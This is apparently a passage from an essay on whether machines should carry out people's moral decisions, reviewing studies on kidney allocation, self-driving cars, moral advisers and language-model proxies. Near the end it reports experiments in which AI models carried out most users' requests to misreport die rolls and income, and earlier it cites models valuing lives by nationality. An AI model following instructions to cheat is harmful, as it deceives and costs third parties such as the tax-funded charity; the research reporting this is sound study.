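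Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, carried out a simple version of the method, without the corrections. They asked 100 people online which features should count in allocating kidneys. The most popular answers were age (which the researchers had mentioned as an example), health-related habits and general health. They reduced each feature to two options, which gave eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Another 289 people then chose one patient from each pair, making 8,092 choices.

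The researchers analysed these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient *i* a weight *w_i*. The probability that someone chooses *i* over *j* is

*w_i* / (*w_i* + *w_j*)

If two patients have weights of 1 and 0.25, the first has a 1/1.25, or 80%, chance of being chosen. The computer estimates the weights that best fit the actual choices. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so Freedman and colleagues set the highest at 1.

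| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Weight | Chance of being chosen over the top patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No | 1.000 | – |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 0.236 | 19% |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No | 0.103 | 9% |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No | 0.070 | 7% |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 0.036 | 3% |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Yes | 0.024 | 2% |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No | 0.011 | 1% |
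| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Yes | 0.003 | 0.3% |

A simpler model needs only three numbers. Cancer multiplies a patient's weight by about 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09. A 70-year-old heavy drinker without cancer then gets 0.13 × 0.09, or about 0.012, close to the 0.011 in the table. (The paper appears to print the simpler model's weights in the wrong rows, but multiplying the factors shows where each belongs.)

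These weights measure how widely people agree, not how much more one life matters than another. The top patient's weight is over four times the second patient's because about 81% of people would choose the first, but those people might consider the decision close. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their program first found the largest number of transplants it could arrange. Among the sets of matches with that many transplants, it then chose the one with the highest total weight, so a young patient could never displace two older ones.

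In simulations of five years of daily matching, the original program and the new one each found a match for about 62% of patients. The original matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. Nearly all the change affected patients who were hard to match because of their own blood type or their donor's. When the researchers substituted weights that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the results were almost the same.

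When the machine only breaks ties, errors in the size of the weights therefore do little harm as long as their order is right. A machine that had to compare one patient with two others would need an accurate measure of how much each patient counts.

The weights also combine the views of 289 people. A surgeon who thinks age should make no difference would be handing the decision to strangers, so the argument from considered moral views holds only for a model of the surgeon's own choices.

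### An adviser that starts from the user's principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that starts with its user's principles. Suppose someone who cares about the environment wants to throw away a cup, but doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. The software would find out and recommend a bin.

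The idea of an artificial adviser comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas the adviser's verdicts depend on the user's principles. For example, it would recommend a restaurant to a user who wants to reduce animal suffering. Users who can't state their principles would answer questions about what they consider right in various situations, and the adviser would work out rules from their answers. It could also rank the options by how well they meet the user's standards, and take a partner's values into account when booking a table for two.

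Such an adviser would be most useful when the user lacks facts. When the user's principles conflict, it needs the weight the user gives each one. For example, someone who cares about both animal welfare and fair pay may find that a vegetarian restaurant underpays its staff. If people are bad at stating these weights, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg believe, the adviser will have to infer them from people's choices, much as the hybrid method does.

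*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the criticism that these advisers are designed as if moral principles were stable and universal, while people's values depend on context and change with experience. Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal doesn't require universal principles, because each user supplies their own. But it does require the user's answers to be reasonably stable, and it needs a way to choose between them when they conflict.

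### Approving of a car and buying it

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys with a total of 1,928 people. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined themselves in a car with a family member, then rated how likely they were to buy it from 0 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise deaths, and 50 for one that would protect its passengers.

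By Rawls's standard, approval looks more like a considered judgement than reluctance to buy does, because a buyer stands to gain from the self-protective car. But some reluctant buyers may have thought carefully about their choice. A parent can believe, after calm reflection, that they ought to protect their own child before strangers. Another buyer may think it fair to accept the risk only if other owners do too.

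The argument for handing over decisions requires people to knowingly give the machine the moral views they approve of. Many of these people apparently wouldn't do that with a car, whichever of their answers is more considered. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't just ask owners what is moral and program the car with their answers. It could show them what the car would do with their own family on board, and let them confirm or change the instructions.

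In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) had 189 people drive in virtual reality. Obstacles appeared in both lanes, and the driver had four seconds to choose a lane before the car hit someone. The screen went black just before the collision. People were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. They also took the victims' ages into account and would swerve onto a pavement if that saved more lives.

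These drivers seem more altruistic than Bonnefon's buyers, but sacrificing oneself in a simulation carries no risk. Their average age was 24, so many of them probably didn't have children to think about. A car that copied their choices would also sometimes break the rules of Germany's ethics commission, which forbid distinguishing between potential victims by age.

Designers may not need simulators to collect people's moral views. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual reality with written descriptions and varied the time limit. Neither the presentation nor the time limit strongly affected people's moral choices in driving dilemmas. This makes questionnaires more credible, but it weakens the argument for handing decisions to a machine. If people choose much the same way under a time limit, a machine may have little to correct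 in emergencies that leave a few seconds to think. However, neither method can reproduce real fear, and many real emergencies leave less time than Bergmann's four seconds.

### Asking the same person again

Researchers usually ask people for their moral views only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the patients and their features in a different order.

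The researchers defined stability as the percentage of times a person made the choice they made more often, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, stability was over 99% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed. For three controversial pairs, it was between 86% and 88%. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. This instability also limits how closely a machine can match the person's answers. A machine that always made their usual choice would match only 86% of their answers, so a measured fidelity of 85% on hard cases would be close to the best possible.

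People took longer over their unusual answers to the controversial pairs than over their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain why they wavered. Their answers were less stable when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. Some may have been indifferent, in which case either choice is faithful to their views.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more people resemble their earlier selves than they resemble strangers, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so had more data. Limited data could also account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models, since models trained on the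 answers of an imaginary, perfectly consistent person agreed only 89% of the time.

These were ordinary Americans deciding about fictional patients, and surgeons may be more consistent. But people waver similarly on other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study in which 8% to 20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

A simple remedy is to ask the same question on several days and use the most frequent answer. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent, at least two of three answers will be the usual one about 95% of the time. But a person's usual answer isn't necessarily their considered one, because they may make the same mistake each time.

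### When the machine changes the answer

A machine that learns someone's moral views may also influence those views. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this at Duke University. The researchers gave participants random feedback about their moral values, said it came from an AI, and then measured how often participants gave a kidney to the patient with the longer life expectancy rather than the one with more dependants.

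Chan and colleagues found only weak evidence that fake AI feedback can influence people's moral judgements, although their poster presents this as the main finding. In the first of three studies, the feedback had no detectable effect. In the second, people who were told that they cared more about life expectancy chose on that basis 56% of the time, compared with 45% for those who got no feedback. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). In the third, the figures were 45% and 40% (*p* = 0.15). Telling people that they cared more about dependants had no clear effect in any study.

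The same feedback had a much stronger effect when it was attributed to "expert psychologists": 60% of choices then favoured life expectancy. People therefore seem open to being told what their values are, but in 2020 they were less inclined to believe it from an AI.

A more recent experiment suggests that an AI has more influence when it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people answered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted moral norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed people about as much as a human majority did.

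This is a problem for the plan to have users confirm their instructions. If a car's computer explains persuasively why its owner would want to protect the passengers, the owner's agreement may show only that the explanation was persuasive. Users should therefore answer before they see the machine's prediction.

### Language models as proxies

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in advance care planning, in which people say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fifteen people in Singapore told a system built on the language model GPT-4o about their goals and the activities they valued, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. For each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a fatal illness, they decided whether they would want resuscitation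 if their heart stopped. They made each decision before seeing the system's recommendation, and could then give the system feedback for the next round.

People said they agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, which gives the study's reported agreement rate of 86.7%. The recommendation matched the person's own earlier choice in 56 cases, or 75%. In nine cases, people had chosen the opposite and then accepted the system's answer. They may have noticed something they had overlooked after seeing the recommendation, or they may have gone along with it, as people did in the conformity experiment. The 75% figure is therefore the safer measure of how closely the system matched people's own views.

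Even the system's 56 matches out of 75 may owe little to what it knew about each person. According to the study's table of choices, a rule that gave everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. That rule requires seeing the answers first, but with so few people, the difference of three could easily be chance.

The result fits older research. In 2000, the physician William Smucker and colleagues found that the most common preferences in a group predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as accurately as did the relatives or friends the patients had chosen to speak for them. Sim and colleagues note that such proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. A machine could therefore match a proxy without being very accurate, but to show that it represents the individual, it would have to predict that person's choices better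 than the majority's answer does.

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model meant to capture a person's moral views by training on their medical records and their own writing, such as emails and social media posts. They argue that it is feasible and desirable, but they don't measure how accurate it would be. People rarely write about resuscitation in emails, so the predictor would have to infer their wishes from remarks on other subjects.

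Evidence from outside medicine suggests that a lot of personal information helps, but not always by much. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. It correctly predicted about 69% of their answers to a long-running survey of social attitudes. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers, so the model matched their original answers about 85% as often as they did.

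Tianyi Peng and colleagues got less encouraging results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built models of individuals from their answers to earlier surveys and compared the models with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the models' answers and the people's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Knowing more about a person helped predict how they differed from others, but did little to help predict their exact answers. A proxy has to predict a particular decision, so this result is more worrying for patients than for market researchers.

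### Biases in the model itself

A language model also has moral leanings, which can affect what it does on a user's behalf. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with people. The models favoured inaction over action more than people did. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so their decision could change with the wording of the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" when asked whether to divert a trolley, and "no" again when asked whether to leave it on course.

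Nobody could hold both views after thinking about it, so if a proxy gives both answers, at least one of them misrepresents the user's views.

Other leanings are consistent but objectionable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, much as Freedman and colleagues did with people. The fitted preferences implied that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries well above lives in others. Forced choices can make a weak tendency look strong, but a user who thinks nationality shouldn't matter still has reason to check that a proxy built on such a model disregards it.

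These studies tested older models, and current ones may do better or have different biases. Designers can test for both problems by asking the proxy the same question in different words and by changing details the user considers irrelevant.

### Where fidelity is high enough

As in the worked example, handing decisions to the machine increases the number of endorsed choices only if *rf* is greater than *h*, where *r* is how often the machine reads a situation correctly, *f* is its fidelity and *h* is how often the person would make the endorsed choice alone. The machine therefore needs less fidelity when the person would do worse without it.

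A machine could reproduce a person's moral views very accurately in cases with a clear answer. People choose the same patient more than 99% of the time when one has a much stronger claim. But almost everyone agrees about these cases, so a machine could handle them with a shared rule, without information about its user's views.

Choices between kidney patients are the best-studied harder case. Boerstler and colleagues' models of individuals were 89% accurate on average across easy and hard pairs. The patients' records supply most of the facts, so we can assume *r* is close to 1. Handing the decision to the model would then help a surgeon whose choices when tired match his considered views less than 89% of the time. A surgeon working at 3 a.m. could plausibly fall below that rate, but nobody has measured it. He also has time to use the model's prediction as advice and make the decision himself.

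For resuscitation, a fidelity of about 75% would be too low if the patient could still decide. It looks more acceptable if the patient is unconscious and has no one to speak for them. Doctors would then have to compare using the proxy with following what most patients want, and Sim's results don't show that the proxy does better.

The driving studies describe what groups of people prefer, so they don't show how well a car could predict one owner's choices. But a car may not have to predict them if its owner can give it a few priorities, such as never mounting a pavement where people are walking. The owner could watch the car apply these priorities in simulated emergencies and confirm them on several days. The car would then need speed and good sensors more than the ability to predict its owner's choices, though it would still have to predict them in emergencies that the instructions didn't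 cover.

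## Why people object more to machines making moral decisions

Many people would object to letting a car decide whom to endanger, even if it followed moral priorities that its owner had tested and confirmed. They may doubt that it would decide well, or they may think a machine shouldn't make such a decision even if it would decide well.

### Nine studies of life-and-death decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies that tested this objection with people in the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a person or a computer making a decision and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make it.

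| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky operation on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky operation on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Average of a good and a bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 |

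The gap for driving is 1.6 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human driver would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the computer about 87% of the time. The figure is 67% for the successful operation, which has the smallest gap in the table. The average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found in experiments on consumers corresponds to 56%. People seem to object more when a decision is moral, but the comparison is loose because the experiments asked different questions. Bigman and Gray didn't include any decisions without a moral side, and they acknowledge that the same aversion might appear in those decisions too.

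In the surgical case, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. People preferred the doctor to decide even when they read that the child had recovered. A successful missile strike also raised the ratings of the officer and the computer by similar amounts. People therefore don't object to machines making these decisions just because they blame them for failures.

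Participants could accept that this decision turned out well and still expect the computer to do worse than a doctor over many cases. One good result is weak evidence that a machine is reliable. If a computer approved every such operation without looking at the patient, 95% of patients would still survive.

### Machines that seem not to think or feel

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object because they think a machine lacks a complete mind. Psychologists divide the capacities people see in minds into agency, which is the ability to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience, which is the ability to feel things such as pain and fear. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the members of a parole committee.

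These ratings statistically accounted for about 60% of the gap in acceptability in the parole study, and no significant gap remained in either surgical study after accounting for them. Perceived agency helped explain the gap every time the researchers measured it. Perceived experience usually did too, but not when the operation succeeded.

This kind of analysis can't show which attitude came first. Participants may have rated the computer's mind lower because they disliked the idea of it deciding. In the missile studies, people credited the decision maker with more of a mind when the strike succeeded than when it killed children, which suggests that approval may influence ratings of mind as well as be influenced by them.

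### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

A better test is to change what people believe about the machine's mind. Bigman and Gray played some participants a recording in which the surgical computer spoke expressively and said it had emotions. Others heard a flat voice say that it had none. The expressive voice raised ratings of the computer's capacity to feel, but only from 1.14 to 1.95, and it didn't make the computer significantly more acceptable as a decision maker. People may have found an emotional computer unsettling, as the researchers suggest, or they may not have believed that it had emotions.

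People were more willing to involve a computer when it only gave advice. When 100 people chose who should decide about an operation, 64 chose a doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer.

The third remedy was to give the computer a better record. When participants read that the doctor and the computer each made successful decisions 75% of the time, only 7% chose the computer. 72% chose the computer when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. The other 28% preferred the doctor, whose decisions would fail 20 more times in every 100.

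The advantage disappeared when other participants rated only the doctor or only the computer, although they also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. For these participants, a success rate of 95% rather than 75% made no significant difference to how acceptable either was. If the ratings measured confidence in a decision, the more successful doctor should have been rated higher. Moor's distinction between the power to decide and the ability to decide could explain this result. People may have been rating authority to decide, which a doctor has by profession, and may have considered ability only when they had to choose between the doctor and the computer.

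Many people would therefore let a machine make a moral decision if they could see that refusing it would lead to more deaths. But more than a quarter refused even then, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the machine's success rate.

### Trusting the adviser and taking the advice

Later studies have found that people also distrust machines that only give moral advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Participants particularly distrusted advisers, human or AI, who recommended utilitarian choices, such as sacrificing one person to save several, and they expected AI to make such choices. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

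People may follow advice from a machine they distrust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but they still tended to move their moral judgements towards an AI's advice. People's stated views of machines in general are therefore a poor guide to how much a particular recommendation will influence them.

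A more recent experiment, reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people want an adviser that shares their decisions or their reasons. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who valued caring for others above success, one dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. One adviser recommended the party because going would show that they cared. Another recommended it because keeping the commitment would strengthen their reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

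When participants chose whom they would ask for advice, 40% of choices went to the adviser with their values but the opposite decision, 31% to the one that shared both, and 29% to the one that shared only their decision. Participants may have wanted someone to challenge their decision in terms they accepted. But the researchers inferred those decisions from the questionnaire without asking participants what they would do, so the "opposite" advice may sometimes have been what a participant already favoured.

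Participants no longer preferred the contrary adviser when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to someone, allocating a donation or screening job candidates. The bigger change was that they wanted no adviser in 38% of choices when it would act for them, compared with 12% when they would only consult it in the same situations. They refused almost as often for personal messages (37%) as for decisions about other people (40%), so concern for others doesn't seem to be the main reason.

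Matching a machine to someone's values doesn't seem to be enough to make them hand over a decision. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants had to pick an adviser for each new task without seeing what it would do. An owner who has watched a car apply their priorities has more reason to trust it. If they still refuse, they could give any of five well-known philosophical arguments.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

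The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because a machine made the decision that caused it. People are normally responsible for what they control. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and its user may both be unable to predict what it will do, so neither seems to have enough control to deserve blame.

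The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) considered an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming its programmers would be unfair if they had warned the army that it might choose targets they hadn't foreseen. The commander didn't order the attack, and the more freely the weapon chooses, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. The weapon can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths.

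Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This would give victims someone to hold accountable, but a person can volunteer to take the blame without deserving it. A better reply is that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a decision. A commander who releases such a machine knowing that one attack in 1,000 will hit surrendering soldiers is responsible for taking that risk, though not for choosing those particular soldiers.

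If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame. That also happens when a carefully tested medicine kills a patient, and a fund can compensate the family without blaming anyone. The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to demand testing and to settle who pays for harm, but it doesn't show that people must never hand such decisions to machines. If Arkin were right that robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, refusing to use them would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that someone could be blamed for them.

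The gap narrows further when the machine carries out its owner's considered moral views. In the earlier example, the car would do what its owner's views support in about 81 of 100 emergencies. The owner is answerable for those choices because they follow from the owner's own decisions. In about 5, the computer would misread the scene, which is for the manufacturer to answer for. In the other 14, it would read the scene correctly but do something the owner would reject.

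The gap remains mainly in those 14 emergencies. Even there, the manufacturer may be at fault for testing the car too little, or the owner for giving careless instructions. The owner's responsibility depends on whether they knew what they were asking for. If a car inferred its owner's moral views from their emails and never showed them the result, it would be unfair to blame the owner for a view they never confirmed.

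### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argued that something would be wrong with using an autonomous weapon even if it always picked the right target. Their example is a racist soldier who joins the army to kill people of a certain race, but obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets. Most people would be reluctant to send him into battle, although his actions are the same as a good soldier's. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this is because killing someone requires acting for the right reasons, and a machine can't act for moral reasons at all. They consider this a real objection to such weapons, but think a large enough moral benefit could outweigh it.

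One reply is that acting for bad reasons is different from acting for no reasons. The racist soldier holds his victims in contempt, and his commanders have good reason to fear what he will do when nobody is watching, whereas a machine has no contempt for anyone. A guided missile doesn't act for reasons either, and people judge its use by the reasons of whoever fired it.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that a person chose the missile's target, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own. But this answer is weaker when the machine applies its user's considered moral views. Suppose a woman leaves money to a hospital because she cares about sick children, and a bored bank clerk makes the transfer after her death. The clerk's boredom doesn't make the woman's gift less generous. Similarly, if a car brakes because its owner instructed it never to endanger pedestrians for the sake of speed,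 it acts on the owner's concern for pedestrians, although it has no concern of its own.

Unlike the clerk, the car sometimes has to choose in situations its owner never considered. It may then reach the right answer through an irrelevant pattern in its data. Suppose a model predicts a surgeon's choices correctly because the patients he favours happen to live near the hospital. It would fail when a patient with an equally strong claim lived far away. This resembles Weizenbaum's complaint that computers decide on bases no human being should accept, but designers can test for this problem, as they can for other biases, by changing irrelevant details and seeing whether the decision changes.

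The participants in Park and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been sensible to want an adviser that shared their reasons. If an adviser recommends the birthday party for the sake of someone's reputation, its advice matches a caring person's only by coincidence, and will probably differ when kindness would not help that reputation.

### Taking moral answers on trust

Most people believe that there are more than four phases of matter only because physicists say so, and few people object. It seems much stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor says so. Philosophers call this moral deference: adopting a moral judgement because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) lists several explanations of what is wrong with it. People who defer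 may stop developing their own moral understanding, contribute less to their moral community, or live by judgements that aren't authentically theirs.

Another explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify, which is the same problem of fuzzy standards that Moor raised. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has pointed out that people can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather but have no comparable independent check on someone's moral judgements.

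These explanations don't show that deference is always wrong. David Enoch argued in 2014 that people sometimes ought to defer, because relying on a worse judgement puts others at risk. Suppose you have good evidence that you are right about a certain kind of moral question 70% of the time and a friend is right 90% of the time. If you always followed your own judgement instead of your friend's, you would act wrongly in 20 more cases out of every 100, and any improvement in your moral understanding might not matter to the people you wronged. Enoch's argument works only if you can tell that your friend is the better judge, which McGrath doubts.

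Landes and colleagues tested whether people who take an AI's moral advice are deferring to it or responding to its reasons. In one study, 189 people in Britain read everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger for $300. They also read advice that the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. Selfish advice led to judgements about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than altruistic advice did. The supposed author of the advice made no significant difference to the judgements, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

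In a second study, 490 people first asked an AI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give either useful or useless answers. For example, it told one participant to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share by using daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. The AI then gave advice on a moral dilemma, and people who had received useless answers followed that advice as much as people who had received useful ones.

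This could mean participants judged the advice by its reasons and ignored where it came from. But in a third study, a recommendation with good reasons persuaded people no more than one with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept moral advice that seems good enough without thinking much about why. A more charitable explanation is that a recommendation to keep a promise, even without reasons, reminds people of reasons they already know. Either way, people who say they distrust machines may still defer to them.

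The objection is much weaker when a machine applies moral views its user already holds. If a self-driving car follows priorities its owner has confirmed, the owner isn't deferring to anyone, just as someone who keeps a resolution they made last year isn't. The owner formed the moral judgement and can give the reasons for it.

A machine could also go beyond its user's current views and predict what they would think if they were better informed. A user who accepts that prediction because the machine made it is again deferring to the machine on a moral question, even if the machine describes the answer as the user's own. This is another reason for users to consider the missing facts themselves before they see the prediction.

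### Whose dilemma it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation. You can give a complicated tax return to an accountant, and it doesn't matter who does the sums. But suppose a woman has to decide whether to look after her father at home or move him into a care home. She can ask friends for advice, but if she let one of them decide for her, she would seem to have misunderstood what kind of problem it was. Sparrow also thinks that the force of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's own life, so a friend who has nursed a dying parent can tell her things that would sound hollow from a machine.

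This describes some dilemmas well, but in others it gives the decision maker too much importance. The surgeon choosing who gets a kidney may feel that the choice is his to make, but the patients on the waiting list have far more at stake. If a computer would allocate the kidney more fairly, the surgeon's relationship to the dilemma is a weak reason to let him decide instead.

Sparrow's argument still largely holds when the machine knows the person's considered moral views. The daughter may not yet have a settled view about her father, and thinking the question through may be how she forms one. Boerstler and colleagues found that people often change their answers to hard moral questions. If a machine predicted her most likely answer and acted on it, it would cut short thinking that she had reason to finish herself. She will also have to live with the decision and explain it to her father.

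This argument is very weak when applied to a car that is about to crash. A driver with a second and a half to react can't face the dilemma in Sparrow's sense, whether or not a machine takes over. A driver who thought about it calmly beforehand and gave the car instructions took the dilemma more seriously than one who relied on reflexes.

### The dignity of the people affected

A related argument concerns the people affected by a decision. Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, warned in 2013 that letting robots decide whom to kill could deny people's dignity. A soldier can recognise the enemy as a human being and hesitate, but a machine only processes measurements of the person it kills. Susienka's claim that a convicted person is owed a human judge has a similar basis.

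Critics reply that conventional weapons are no better. An artillery shell kills people the gunner never sees, and it is hard to believe that killing them this way respects their dignity more than using a robot that checks whether they are surrendering. Human decisions can be degrading too. A patient who doesn't get a kidney because the surgeon liked someone else more has reason to feel insulted.

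The argument is stronger when the people affected would otherwise get a hearing. A prisoner who asks for parole can explain himself to a committee, whose members can ask questions and, if they refuse, tell him why. Bigman and Gray's participants read that victims' emotional testimony also matters in such decisions. Even a computer that perfectly predicted the committee's verdict would deprive the prisoner and the victims of that hearing. A committee that keeps the hearing but asks a computer for advice avoids much of this loss.

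It doesn't help a prisoner that the machine deciding his case follows an official's considered moral views, because he doesn't get to apply his own. Similarly, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never agreed to its owner's priorities. Pedestrians are entitled to priorities that give their lives proper weight, which is a reason for the law to limit what owners may tell their cars to do. But in a crash, the machine doesn't deprive the pedestrian of a chance to be heard, because a panicking driver couldn't have given them one.

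### Cheating through a machine

The replies to these arguments depend on people giving a machine moral views they endorse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people may instead ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves.

In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Some chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. Others set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

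| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a program, with a choice of examples | about 50% |
| Through a program, with a dial | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the program. About half used it, and the results were almost the same. The researchers think that a dial or a set of examples lets people profit from cheating without explicitly telling the program to cheat.

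The 15% figure makes the dial look worse than it is. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the pattern held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the counting method can't fully explain it. Explicit rules also reduced honesty by 20 percentage points, which the researchers hadn't expected.

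In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating on the die rolls, and they asked this of people about as often as they asked it of machines. In a task about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%.

Human and AI agents differed much more in how they behaved than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% of these requests in the tax task and 95% in the dice task. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may refuse more often. A general reminder about fairness had little effect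 on most of the tested models. Adding a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly prohibited misreporting worked best.

The experiments show that a machine can follow its user's instructions perfectly and still act against the user's considered moral views. Suppose a car had a dial from "most careful" to "fastest". An owner who would never squeeze past a cyclist might turn it two notches towards "fastest" without thinking of cyclists. A human chauffeur might refuse to drive like that, but the car would do it on every trip. The stakes in the experiments were only a few cents, however, so they don't show that people would instruct a car to endanger someone.

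Such a dial would also weaken the reply to the responsibility gap, because the owner could say they only asked for a quicker journey. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy to claim you didn't know how the machine would interpret your instructions. A car could instead ask its owner whether it may pass within a metre of a cyclist to save ten seconds. Most people would probably say no, and anyone who said yes would know what they had asked for.

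## When refusing a more accurate machine is rational

A car can follow its owner's confirmed instructions on thousands of trips and then do something terrible on the next one. In a 2013 Oxford Uehiro Centre post on moral outsourcing, Sean OHeigeartaigh gave this kind of failure as his main reason for caution. He thought a machine might soon decide as well as a person, or better, 99.99% of the time in limited situations such as choosing a medical treatment, but he worried about the other 0.01%.

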